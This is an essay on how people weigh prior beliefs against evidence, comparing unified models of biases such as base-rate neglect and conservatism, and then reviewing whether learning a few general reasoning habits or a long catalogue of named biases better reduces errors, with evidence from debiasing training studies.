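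Conservatism can be illustrated with two equally likely bags of red and blue chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. Someone draws 12 chips from one bag, putting each back before drawing the next, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. The sample has four more red chips than blue, so the correct odds that it came from the mostly red bag are (70/30)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. With b = 0.3, the odds are only 2.8 to 1, or about 73%. (The value of a doesn't matter here, because the prior odds are even and their log is 0.) The psychologist Ward Edwards reported in the 1960s that people's answers mostly fell between 70% and 80%.

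So one formula can produce both errors, but it doesn't explain why b should be 1 for a witness and 0.3 for a handful of chips. A single answer doesn't determine the weights either. In the cab problem, a = 0.4 and b = 1.5 also give 80%, and someone with those weights would be exaggerating the evidence rather than ignoring the base rate.

### A theory of what sets the weights

Kopp (2026), in *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty*, tries to explain where the weights come from. Kopp assumes that the two weights add up to 1 because people have limited attention, so if prior beliefs get a weight of γ, new evidence gets 1 − γ. Kopp then sorts biases by ranges of γ, called "weighting regimes". When γ is above 0.5, prior beliefs dominate, which is supposed to explain conservatism, anchoring and confirmation bias. When it is below 0.5, evidence dominates, which is supposed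 to explain base-rate neglect, representativeness and availability.

The theory is hierarchical, with three levels. On the first, people combine prior beliefs with evidence. On the second, they learn how reliable each source is from how well it has predicted events. On the third, they learn how predictable their surroundings are, which affects how they judge reliability. People give prior beliefs more weight if those beliefs have been reliable and come to mind easily. They give evidence more weight if it has been reliable and is salient, meaning that it attracts attention. A witness to a hit-and-run is more salient than a ball from an urn, so the theory predicts that people will rely more on the witness.

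An earlier article, *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (Kopp, 2025), supports part of this with answers that 48 people gave in 1988. Each person solved 12 problems with the same structure, some about urns and others about cabs. On average, the base rate was 15% and each ball or witness pointed to the right colour 77.5% of the time. The table shows the average answers to the urn problems and the standard cab problems that used probabilities.

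| Evidence | Correct answer | Urns | Cabs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ball or witness | 38% | 38% | 60% |
| Three balls or witnesses in agreement | 88% | 36% | 72% |

The same people neglected the base rate when there was one witness and hardly responded to three balls. This is good evidence that the errors depend on the problem, and not simply on whether a person tends to overreact or underreact.

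This result is weaker evidence that people weigh the two sources against each other. The average answer for one ball was right, but only 29% of people were within three percentage points of it. Another 35% gave roughly the base rate, and 25% gave roughly the accuracy of the ball. In the cab problem with one witness, 60% gave the witness's accuracy. Many people therefore seem to have picked one of the numbers in the problem, and averaging their answers makes it look as if they gave some weight to both.

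The story also can't be the only thing that affects γ. The average log odds imply that γ rose from 0.58 with one ball to 0.79 with three, and from 0.28 with one witness to 0.51 with three. If people ignored how many balls they had seen, γ would be about 0.6 in both urn problems, so insensitivity to sample size explains those answers just as well. Kopp also expected people to use the base rate more when it described drivers involved in hit-and-run accidents instead of cabs in the city, but this made no clear difference.

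The 2026 theory makes a prediction that could distinguish it from its rivals. If the evidence is usually informative, salience should at first make people rely more on it, but this effect should shrink or even reverse as they learn what is reliable. If the evidence is usually noisy, the effect of salience should last or grow. Kopp acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for this kind of learning.

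The mathematics needs work before anyone can test the theory properly. In the article's example formulas, the value of each source depends on the logarithm of its reliability. Reliability is a number between 0 and 1, so the logarithm is negative, and making a source more reliable can lower its weight instead of raising it. For example, if prior beliefs and evidence both have a reliability of 0.5, and cost and salience have no effect, each gets half the weight. Raising the reliability of the prior beliefs to 0.9 lowers their weight to 13%.

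Making the weights add up to 1 also has strange consequences. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the death penalty deters crime, gives prior beliefs a weight of 0.8 and reads two equally strong studies that disagree. The studies cancel out, so the person's odds fall from 9:1 to about 5.8:1 (9^0.8), which is 85%. This predicts that people become less extreme, but the participants in the 1979 experiment reported becoming more extreme. Similarly, someone who draws chips one at a time and updates after each would never be more than 70% sure of the mostly red bag, even after a hundred red chips in a row. Each new belief is an average of the old one and what a single chip implies.

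Kopp describes γ as the combined result of several influences, and doesn't claim that one basic mechanism causes every bias. That makes the theory more plausible, but two people could then have the same γ for different reasons.

### Too much from weak evidence, too little from strong

A simpler theory predicts the error from the strength of the evidence, which experimenters can set in advance. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Michael Thaler (2021) argue that people often know which way news should change their beliefs but not by how much. When people are unsure how strong a piece of evidence is, they treat it as closer to average strength than it is, so they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

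In their first experiment, 500 people online learned about two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed them one card from it, and they estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. In the main version, the decks mirrored each other, so if 60% of one deck was spades, 60% of the other was diamonds. The correct probability that the card came from the deck with more of its suit was then that suit's share of that deck. The researchers varied this share from 50.5% to 95.3% across 16 strengths of evidence. They used decks of 337 or 1,665 cards to make the proportions hard to work out.

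Nearly everyone changed their belief in the right direction. On average, they treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. The switch came when the suit made up about 64% of the deck. If strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the curve that best fits the answers is

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

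Converting this back into probabilities gives the following answers:

| Correct answer | Answer on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- |
| 52% | 53% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 83% |

The overreaction to a single weak card is therefore only about a percentage point, although small overreactions could add up for someone who checks the news every hour. It doesn't seem to come from a dislike of answering "50%", since 96% of people gave that answer when the two decks were identical. Earlier researchers missed the overreaction because they rarely looked for it. In the 21 papers on such tasks that Benjamin reviewed in 2019, no experiment with a single draw of this kind used a share below 60%.

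Augenblick and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 people and base rates of a quarter, a third and a half. They found the same pattern, and people gave the base rate about 98% of its proper weight. In the cab problem, many people seem to give it no weight, so a theory with a fixed value of *a* would fail in one of the two tasks.

In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each of several made or missed shots. The researchers compared the fans' estimates with those of a calculator based on past games. The fans overreacted to shots in the first quarter, which matter little, and underreacted to shots in the fourth, which matter a lot. This result makes it less likely that confusing arithmetic alone causes the effect.

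The researchers also looked at betting and financial markets, where nobody knows the correct probability at each moment. They used the fact that when people follow Bayes' rule, the squared changes in their beliefs add up, on average, to the uncertainty they lose, where the uncertainty of a belief p is p(1 − p). Suppose two teams are evenly matched, so the uncertainty is 0.25. News arrives that should change one team's chance to 60% or 40%, and then the game is played. A Bayesian's average squared changes are 0.01 for the news and 0.24 for the result, or 0.25 in total. Someone who moves to 70% or 30% instead has average squared changes of 0.04 and 0.25, or 0.29 in total, and the researchers can detect the overreaction from the extra 0.04.

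By this test, prices in a sports betting market covering about 260,000 events moved too much early on, when news was weak, and too little near the end. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index showed a similar pattern over roughly 20 years, switching from too much movement to too little about two weeks before the options expired. This evidence is less direct than that from the card experiment, because prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk and the researchers used the time remaining to stand in for the strength of the news.

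The theory is about imprecise estimates, and the effect was stronger in people whose estimates were probably less precise, including those who gave more erratic answers or felt less certain. The effect also shrank with practice. However, the theory doesn't predict where the switch should be. The switch came at about 68% for the larger decks and 61% for the smaller ones, although only the proportions should matter. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people may have paid some attention to the difference in the number of cards.

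Signal strength alone also can't explain the original pair of errors. The witness in the cab problem is fairly strong evidence, so the theory predicts that people will underreact to it. With the correct base rate, the fitted curve predicts an answer of 35%, not the usual 80%. For the 12 chips, it predicts about 90%, still well above the usual answers. Augenblick and colleagues found that people react less to several signals than to one signal of the same total strength. This second bias may account for some of the difference.

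### When people neglect more than one thing

The direction of the error also differs between kinds of task. In *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, Bastianello and Imas (2025) note that people mostly underreact when they infer which bag or deck a sample came from, but mostly overreact when they forecast economic figures. Forecasters underreact more often when they predict the near future or figures that change slowly.

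*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) attributes such differences to which features of a problem people neglect. People start from an idea of how strong such evidence usually is and adjust it only for features they notice. Neglecting one feature makes them overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, but neglecting several can make them overreact to both. Suppose Nadia is used to polls of 1,000 people and doesn't notice that today's polls asked only 50. She may make too much of both a two-point lead and a ten-point lead, because both polls are less informative than she assumes.

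*Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also combines attention with imprecise thinking. In its model, people first simplify a problem by attending to what stands out, then process the simplified problem imprecisely. The model predicts, for example, overreaction in complex environments.

These models cover more cases than signal strength alone, but they could also make failed predictions easier to explain away. If people overreact to strong evidence, a researcher could always say they neglected another feature. Researchers can prevent this by stating beforehand which features people will neglect, or by changing what people notice and checking whether the error changes as predicted. Bastianello and Imas report experiments that support their model and its mechanism.

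### Fitting an answer and predicting one

Researchers can choose the weights to fit any single answer, just as they can choose the costs in resource-rational models. So calling base-rate neglect "a = 0" only describes it more precisely, unless the same weight also predicts people's answers in another task.

Boos, Seer and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Inference*, compared five models on urn problems. Exact Bayesian reasoning and complete base-rate neglect, which have no adjustable settings, described people's answers poorly. Models that allowed people to distort probabilities did better, and letting the distortion differ between people and between versions of the task seemed critical. Such variation is realistic, but each additional setting makes it easier to fit answers researchers already have.

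Statistical model comparison can penalize this flexibility. Suppose researchers test two theories on ten new tasks, and people either overreact or underreact in each one. The strict theory predicts a direction for each task, with a 20% chance of being wrong. The flexible theory has a weight that researchers set after seeing each result, so beforehand it gives each direction a 50% chance. The strict theory is right on eight tasks, and the flexible one can be adjusted to match all ten.

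One standard method compares how probable each theory made the actual results before anyone saw them. That probability is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, for the strict theory and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, for the flexible one. The results therefore favour the strict theory by about 7 to 1, even though the flexible one fits better afterwards. If the strict theory had been right on only six tasks, the results would have favoured the flexible one by about 2 to 1, so a theory gains from being strict only if its predictions are accurate enough.

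The curve for the card experiment does well by this standard, because two fitted numbers describe answers to 16 strengths of evidence and the theory requires the error to switch in one direction only. Kopp's weighting does less well on the urns and cabs, because a single γ for each story doesn't fit the four averages in the table, and using a separate γ for each average fits all four but predicts nothing new.

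Two theories can also appear to confirm each other when they are the same idea under different names. Psychologists call this the jangle fallacy. Oeberst and colleagues feared it had happened with belief-consistent information processing and coherence-based reasoning. They point out that researchers usually measure either how a belief distorts the evidence or how the evidence changes the belief. Measuring both in the same experiment would show whether the distinction is worth keeping.

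Different names can also hide mathematical similarities. For two equally likely bags, "γ = 0.7", "b = 0.3" and "severe conservatism" all describe the same answers, so three articles that each use one of these terms would not provide three separate pieces of evidence.

### A test on thousands of gambles

With large datasets, researchers can test how well a simple theory predicts choices it wasn't built to explain. In *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between two gambles in nearly 10,000 problems. They used neural networks to find the best version of each type of theory. For prospect theory, for example, the networks could give any shape to the curves that turn money into subjective value and probabilities into weights, but they had to combine the values and weights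 as the theory requires.

The best version of prospect theory predicted choices better than expected utility theory, which doesn't distort probabilities, and its curves looked broadly like those Kahneman and Tversky had proposed. This is a success for a simple theory. But with enough data, the most accurate models dropped the assumption that people value each gamble independently of the other. These models were very hard to interpret. Peterson and colleagues found a compromise that was almost as accurate, in which people switch between two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighting probabilities depending on the pair of gambles.

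One could call this either a single theory with a switch or a small toolbox. The researchers learned from the choices when the switch operates, so they still need a psychological explanation for it. The dataset also covers only choices between gambles, so good predictions there provide little evidence about hindsight bias or anchoring.

Even in studies of gambles, the source of the data matters. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Dataset Bias in Machine-Learned Theories of Economic Decision-Making*, compared the same online dataset with choices made in a laboratory. When one gamble was plainly better, the online participants were closer to choosing at random than the laboratory participants. A network trained on the laboratory data predicted the online choices much better once the researchers added random errors to it. So some of what looked like a discovery about how people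 value gambles may have been noise from inattentive participants.

### Unification and mechanism

Whether one formula for many biases counts as an explanation depends partly on what an explanation is. The philosopher Michael Friedman argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept as given. Newton's laws, for instance, cover falling apples, tides and planetary orbits, so we no longer need a separate law for each.

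By this standard, weighted updating has not yet unified much. The formula does not predict that b is low for chips or that a is low for the cab problem, so it replaces two unexplained biases with two unexplained weights. The belief that luck evens out does better, because one assumption yields both errors about streaks and helps predict when each will occur.

Philip Kitcher developed the idea in *Explanatory Unification* (1981). He argued that a good theory derives many conclusions from a few patterns of argument, and that these patterns must be stringent, meaning they can't fit just anything. His example of a pattern that fails this test is "God wants it to be so, and whatever God wants is so". It can explain every fact, but only because any fact can be put into it. A formula with freely chosen weights has a similar flaw, because some pair of weights can produce almost any answer to a given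 problem.

Craver (2007), in *Explaining the Brain*, defends a different standard. An explanation must correctly describe a mechanism, which is a set of parts whose activities and organization produce the thing to be explained. In the 1950s, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote equations that accurately predicted the electrical signal in a nerve cell, but they didn't know how the cell's membrane let charged particles through. Craver argues that their equations therefore described the signal without fully explaining it. Later researchers filled this gap by discovering channels in the membrane that open and close. Craver also distinguishes describing how something could work from describing how it actually works.

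A defender of unification can reply that too much detail may hide what different cases have in common. People who are unsure how strong a piece of evidence is should assume its strength is closer to average, whether their uncertainty comes from poor memory, difficult arithmetic or inexperience with basketball. That reason holds at Marr's computational level, and a list of three mechanisms wouldn't include it. The reply seems right, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the signal-strength theory because it covers several processes.

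But knowing the shared reason doesn't tell us which remedy would work. If people misjudge the strength of evidence because the arithmetic is hard, a calculator should help with the card decks. If they misjudge it because they have never watched basketball, they need experience of the game. One equation could describe both errors perfectly even if each remedy fixed only one of them.

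## Learning a few general habits or a long catalogue

If errors that look alike can need different remedies, a person who wants to reason better may have a lot to learn. Popular writers on reasoning often recommend learning many "mental models". Farnam Street's *Mental Models*, a web page that explains about 100 of them, defines a mental model as a simplified explanation of how something works. The page includes scientific ideas such as thermodynamics, and methods such as inversion, which means asking what would guarantee failure and then avoiding it. It also has a section on human judgment, so a named bias counts as one kind of mental model.

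The alternative is to practise a few general habits, such as looking for signs that one is wrong, and use them on every important decision.

### Munger's case for many models

The best-known advocate of breadth is Charlie Munger, Warren Buffett's former partner at Berkshire Hathaway. In *Poor Charlie's Almanack*, a collection of his talks, Munger argues that people can't use facts unless the facts hang together on a "latticework of theory". He recommends learning models from many disciplines, because people who know only one or two will twist reality to fit them, like the man with only a hammer who treats every problem as a nail. But in 1994 he told business students that 80 or 90 models cover about 90% of what a person needs, and that only a handful of these matter a great deal.

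Two years later he used the card game bridge as an example. A player who is a trick or two short has only about six standard ways to win more, but someone who knows just one or two of them will play badly.

Munger, in *The Psychology of Human Misjudgment*, a talk he rewrote in 2005, lists 25 psychological tendencies that often mislead people. He calls them numerous and "quite different", and recommends going through them as a checklist. He applies the checklist to a test in which McDonnell Douglas had to show that passengers could leave a new airliner quickly. The company had many elderly people go down rubber chutes from about 20 feet above a concrete floor. In the morning, about 20 people were seriously injured and the evacuation was too slow. The company tried again that afternoon and failed again, with about 20 more serious injuries, including a case of permanent paralysis.

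Munger finds at least six tendencies here. For example, the company couldn't sell the airliner until it passed the test, it stuck to its plan once it had one, and employees who felt uneasy saw nobody else objecting. His explanation is plausible, but he already knew the outcome when he came up with it. He also wrote his list of tendencies from memory, about 15 years after skimming three psychology textbooks, and he admits that they overlap.

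A better argument for learning many specific patterns is that people often know a general principle but don't notice when it applies. In a 1982 study by McNeil and colleagues, framing treatments by survival or death rates changed doctors' preferences just as it changed patients'. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) describes the same problem with correlation and cause. Most students agree that getting acne the day after eating a chocolate bar doesn't show that chocolate causes acne. But they may judge capital punishment by their ideology and an exercise programme by their own experience, without realizing that the same rule applies.

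### Choosing from a long list

A long list doesn't tell its user which item to apply. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, calls this the "selection problem". He describes such collections as loose sets of truisms and asks which ones are missing. He can think of many from carpentry, such as "measure twice, cut once", but adds that a carpenter's understanding goes beyond the tools.

A longer list also produces more false alarms, in which a bias seems to be affecting a decision but isn't. Suppose someone checks a decision against Munger's 25 tendencies. None of them is affecting it, but each has an independent 10% chance of seeming to. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. With three questions instead of 25, it would be 27%. With a list of 200 biases, the person would get about 20 false alarms.

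The advice can also conflict. Munger suggests people should often give less weight to vivid evidence, because it comes to mind too easily. The morning's injuries were vivid, so a manager with his list could have taken this as a reason to go ahead in the afternoon, and the warning about sticking to a plan as a reason not to. The list gives no way to choose between them, and a person who finds a bias on each side can't assume that they cancel out.

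Caulfield argues in *Memorizing Lists of Cognitive Biases Won't Help* that people will use a long list of biases to defend what they already believe. In his example, someone learns about salience bias (paying more attention to what is striking) and uses it to dismiss concern about the separation of families at the border. Similarly, someone who has learned that experts are overconfident can use this against forecasts they dislike while trusting their own.

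In 2006 the political scientists Taber and Lodge reported that people who knew more about politics were more likely to evaluate political arguments in a biased way, perhaps because they could think of more objections. This suggests that knowledge can make people more one-sided, but it isn't direct evidence about learning the names of biases.

Like Gigerenzer, Caulfield would rather help people match their rules of thumb to their surroundings. He warns against judging a country by its most striking events, because so many of these happen that anyone can mislead people by choosing which ones to show.

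Commoncog's *Putting Mental Models to Practice, Part 2*, an essay by Cedric Chin, adds that most of Farnam Street's models describe the world, so there is nothing to practise. A person can practise updating a belief, for instance, but not thermodynamics. Chin distinguishes descriptions of how people think, standards for how they should think, and methods for meeting those standards. A catalogue of biases consists mostly of descriptions, such as base-rate neglect. A learner also needs a standard, such as Bayes' rule, and a method, such as writing down the base rate before looking at the details.

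### A small toolkit

A small toolkit contains methods that people can use on almost any important judgment. It might consist of these three habits:

- *Ask what one would expect to see if one were wrong, and look for it.* Munger praises Charles Darwin for giving priority to evidence against his own theories.
- *Start from the base rate.* Find out how often things of this kind happen, and only then adjust for what is special about the case.
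- *Give a range and check it later.* Someone who writes down ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time, but finds that only 12 of the last 20 did, should make them wider.

The main advantage is that people can quickly ask all three questions, so they don't have to choose among them. But to find a base rate, they still have to choose what kind of case they are dealing with, and different choices can give very different rates. The three questions also don't cover some errors, such as letting money they can't get back influence a decision or failing to compare a plan with the best alternative, so the toolkit may need a few specific rules as well.

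Even a short routine isn't always worth the effort. Chin suggests that careful checking matters most where mistakes have serious consequences, as in finance or government intelligence. Where the consequences are minor, trial and error may work better.

### One decision, two methods

Suppose Farah is having a house renovated and has to decide when to end the lease on her rented flat. The builder promises to finish in 12 weeks. Each extra week on the lease costs £250, but if she leaves before the house is ready, she will have to pay £900 a week to stay elsewhere.

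Going through Munger's list, she sees that overoptimism and respect for authority could make her trust the builder's promise too much. She may also be giving too much weight to a friend's renovation that ran six months late, because it comes to mind so easily. A strong dislike of losses could make her keep the flat longer than is sensible. Correcting for the first two tendencies would mean planning to leave later, and correcting for the other two would mean leaving earlier, so she still has no date.

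With the small toolkit, she first asks how long the builder's last ten similar jobs took. Two took 12 weeks, three took 14, three took 16 and two took 20. She then asks what she would expect to see if this job were going to be unusually slow. One sign would be materials that can't arrive in time, but she checks the orders and finds nothing wrong. Her range is therefore 12 to 20 weeks, and she can work out the average cost of each date:

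| Keep the flat until | Extra rent | Average cost of staying elsewhere | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week 12 | £0 | £3,060 | £3,060 |
| Week 14 | £500 | £1,620 | £2,120 |
| Week 16 | £1,000 | £720 | £1,720 |
| Week 20 | £2,000 | £0 | £2,000 |

Week 16 is the best of these dates, but the calculation depends on the builder's account of the ten jobs. A builder who wants to seem punctual has a reason to leave out the worst delays. The first item on Munger's list is the power of rewards. If Farah has learned to look for incentives, she is more likely to check with previous customers, so in this case an idea from the catalogue makes the general habit work better.

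### How much training helps

We can't tell from an invented example which approach helps real people more. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested two short forms of training, each covering three biases. Some participants watched a 30-minute video that defined the biases, gave examples and suggested remedies. Others spent about an hour on a computer game that led them into the biases, then gave them feedback on how biased they had been, along with practice. Across two experiments, 481 people completed the training, and 388 took another test 8 or 12 weeks later.

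The table reports each reduction as a Cohen's d, which is roughly the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a 15-point fall in the average is a d of 1.

| Bias | Game: immediately → later | Video: immediately → later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 → 0.89 | 0.49 → 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 → 0.72 | 0.38 → 0.52 |
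| Confirmation bias | 1.09 → 0.58 | 0.38 → 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.66 |
| Social projection | 1.11 → 0.54 | 0.49 → 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 → 1.05 | 1.80 → 1.09 |

Many of these effects are large for such short training. But there was no untrained group, so part of the improvement could come from taking a similar test again or from knowing what the researchers wanted.

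In the first experiment, people who watched the video were better at recognizing the biases and telling them apart, scoring 69 out of 100 compared with 59 for those who played the game. Yet the game reduced overall bias much more (d = 1.68, compared with 0.69). This gives good reason to doubt that memorizing names is enough, although the game also took twice as long, and its advantage was much smaller in the second experiment. The reduction in the bias blind spot suggests that the outcome Caulfield worries about isn't inevitable. Players rated their own bias and then received feedback on it, which may have made it harder to see bias only in other people.

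Randomized trials that compare trained students with a control group have found much smaller effects on average. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) identified 54 such trials with 10,941 participants. They combined 160 results from 41 studies and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of trained students would be less biased than the average untrained student. Every study had an unclear or high risk of distorted results because of its design or reporting, so the true effect could be even smaller. Representativeness seemed particularly hard to change, although it fell the most in Morewedge and colleagues' experiments.

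Longer training on a few specific rules looks more promising. Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students in a critical thinking course with 284 in other philosophy courses. The critical thinking students learned five rules, each with a slogan. The slogan for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, was "If something impresses, it probably regresses". The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case. In the case for considering alternatives, someone opens one of three envelopes, finds $5 and takes it without looking in the other two. Students then spent the rest of the term on harder cases from many subjects. If they missed the rule, the teacher might ask whether the case was like the three envelopes.

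Before and after the course, students rated how much reason certain facts gave them to accept a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). When the only reason for a decision was a sunk cost, the trained group's average rating fell from 5.37 to 1.41, while the other group's stayed at about 5.5. The training had effects between 0.91 and 2.01 for four of the five rules. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, which few students had committed before the course. After 16 months, the four effects were still between 0.83 and 1.06 on new questions, but only 28 trained students took that test. Students had also chosen their own courses, and each test had just one question per rule.

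These results support teaching people to recognize specific cases, but offer less support for teaching a long catalogue of them. The students spent a term practising five rules along with some other material, and nobody could learn 200 biases that thoroughly.

In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) trained people on ten biases. They tested 154 people before the training and again four weeks later. One type of training explained the biases and ways to avoid them, while the other had people look for analogies between situations in which the same bias occurs. According to *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a systematic review, only the analogy training had a lasting benefit, and only in a combined score for four statistical biases, including base-rate neglect and insensitivity to sample size. No single bias showed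 a significant lasting improvement.

### Whether people use it elsewhere

People often fail to carry a skill from one area to another. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very well but are overconfident about general knowledge. Statistical training, however, carries over to some extent. In a 1986 study by Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, taking a statistics course made students more likely to consider regression to the mean in two problems about sport. One asked about the "second-year jinx", in which athletes who do brilliantly in their first year disappoint in their second. Bishop and colleagues calculated effect sizes of 0.48 and 0.42 for how often students used such reasoning, and 0.26 and 0.40 for its quality.

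Morewedge and colleagues tested transfer within one bias. Their game taught people about three forms of confirmation bias, and they measured those forms and three others. Immediately afterwards, the reductions in bias were almost the same for the taught forms (d = 0.78) and the untaught ones (d = 0.79). Eight weeks later, they were 0.24 for the taught forms and 0.65 for the untaught ones, but the difference wasn't significant after adjustment for earlier scores. The players had evidently learned more than the answers to particular puzzles.

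In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether people use what they have learned when nothing reminds them of it. They trained 290 graduate students against confirmation bias, either before or after an unannounced business case, depending on the students' timetables. In the case, students decided whether to enter a car race, a choice modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after take-off. Students trained before the case were 19% less likely to choose to race, the worse option, than those trained after it. APS's *Debiasing Your Decisions* reports that confirmation bias fell by as much in students who worked on the case at least 43 days after training as in those who did so after 11 days.

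PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* takes this result as evidence that training doesn't make people overcorrect, since the trained students chose the better option more often. But the better option was also the cautious one, so training that only made people more doubtful would have had the same effect. Bishop and colleagues addressed this by including two reasonable arguments in their test. After the course, the trained students rated these almost as highly as before, so general scepticism can't explain most of their improvement.

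None of these studies tested whether training against some biases reduces others that the training never mentioned, which is a serious gap in the case for a few general habits. To test this directly, researchers could teach three habits to one group and ten named biases to another for the same number of hours. They would then give both groups unannounced problems involving biases that neither had studied.

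### Why one cause doesn't mean one remedy

*‘Belief-Consistent Information Processing’ vs. ‘Coherence-Based Reasoning’* suggests that if Oeberst and Imhoff are right about a shared mechanism, intelligence analysts could reduce many biases by testing their prior beliefs with the same set of practices. This is part of a broader inference, which may not hold, that a few habits will be enough if biases share a mechanism and a catalogue will be necessary if they don't.

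A general habit can help with errors that have different causes. Asking "What would I see if I were wrong?" could help both a mechanic who has just heard a misleading price for a car and a voter defending a political opinion.

Even if several biases share a single cause, people may still need to learn to recognize each one separately. Suppose that hostile media bias and the bias blind spot both come from the belief "I make correct assessments of the world". Questioning that belief might reduce both, but only if people notice when to do it. To a partisan, the problem looks like a slanted news report rather than their own mistake. They may need a specific reminder, such as to ask how a supporter of the other side would see a report whenever it seems unfair.

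*Unifying Cognitive Biases* (2023), a blog post about Oeberst and Imhoff's article, compares classifying biases to classifying diseases, which doctors can lump into a few types or split into many. It recommends whichever system is most useful. Researchers looking for mechanisms should group biases by cause, but learners may do better to group them by remedy. People who ignore base rates in the cab problem and people who underestimate how long a renovation will take can both start by asking what usually happens, even if the two mistakes have nothing else in common.
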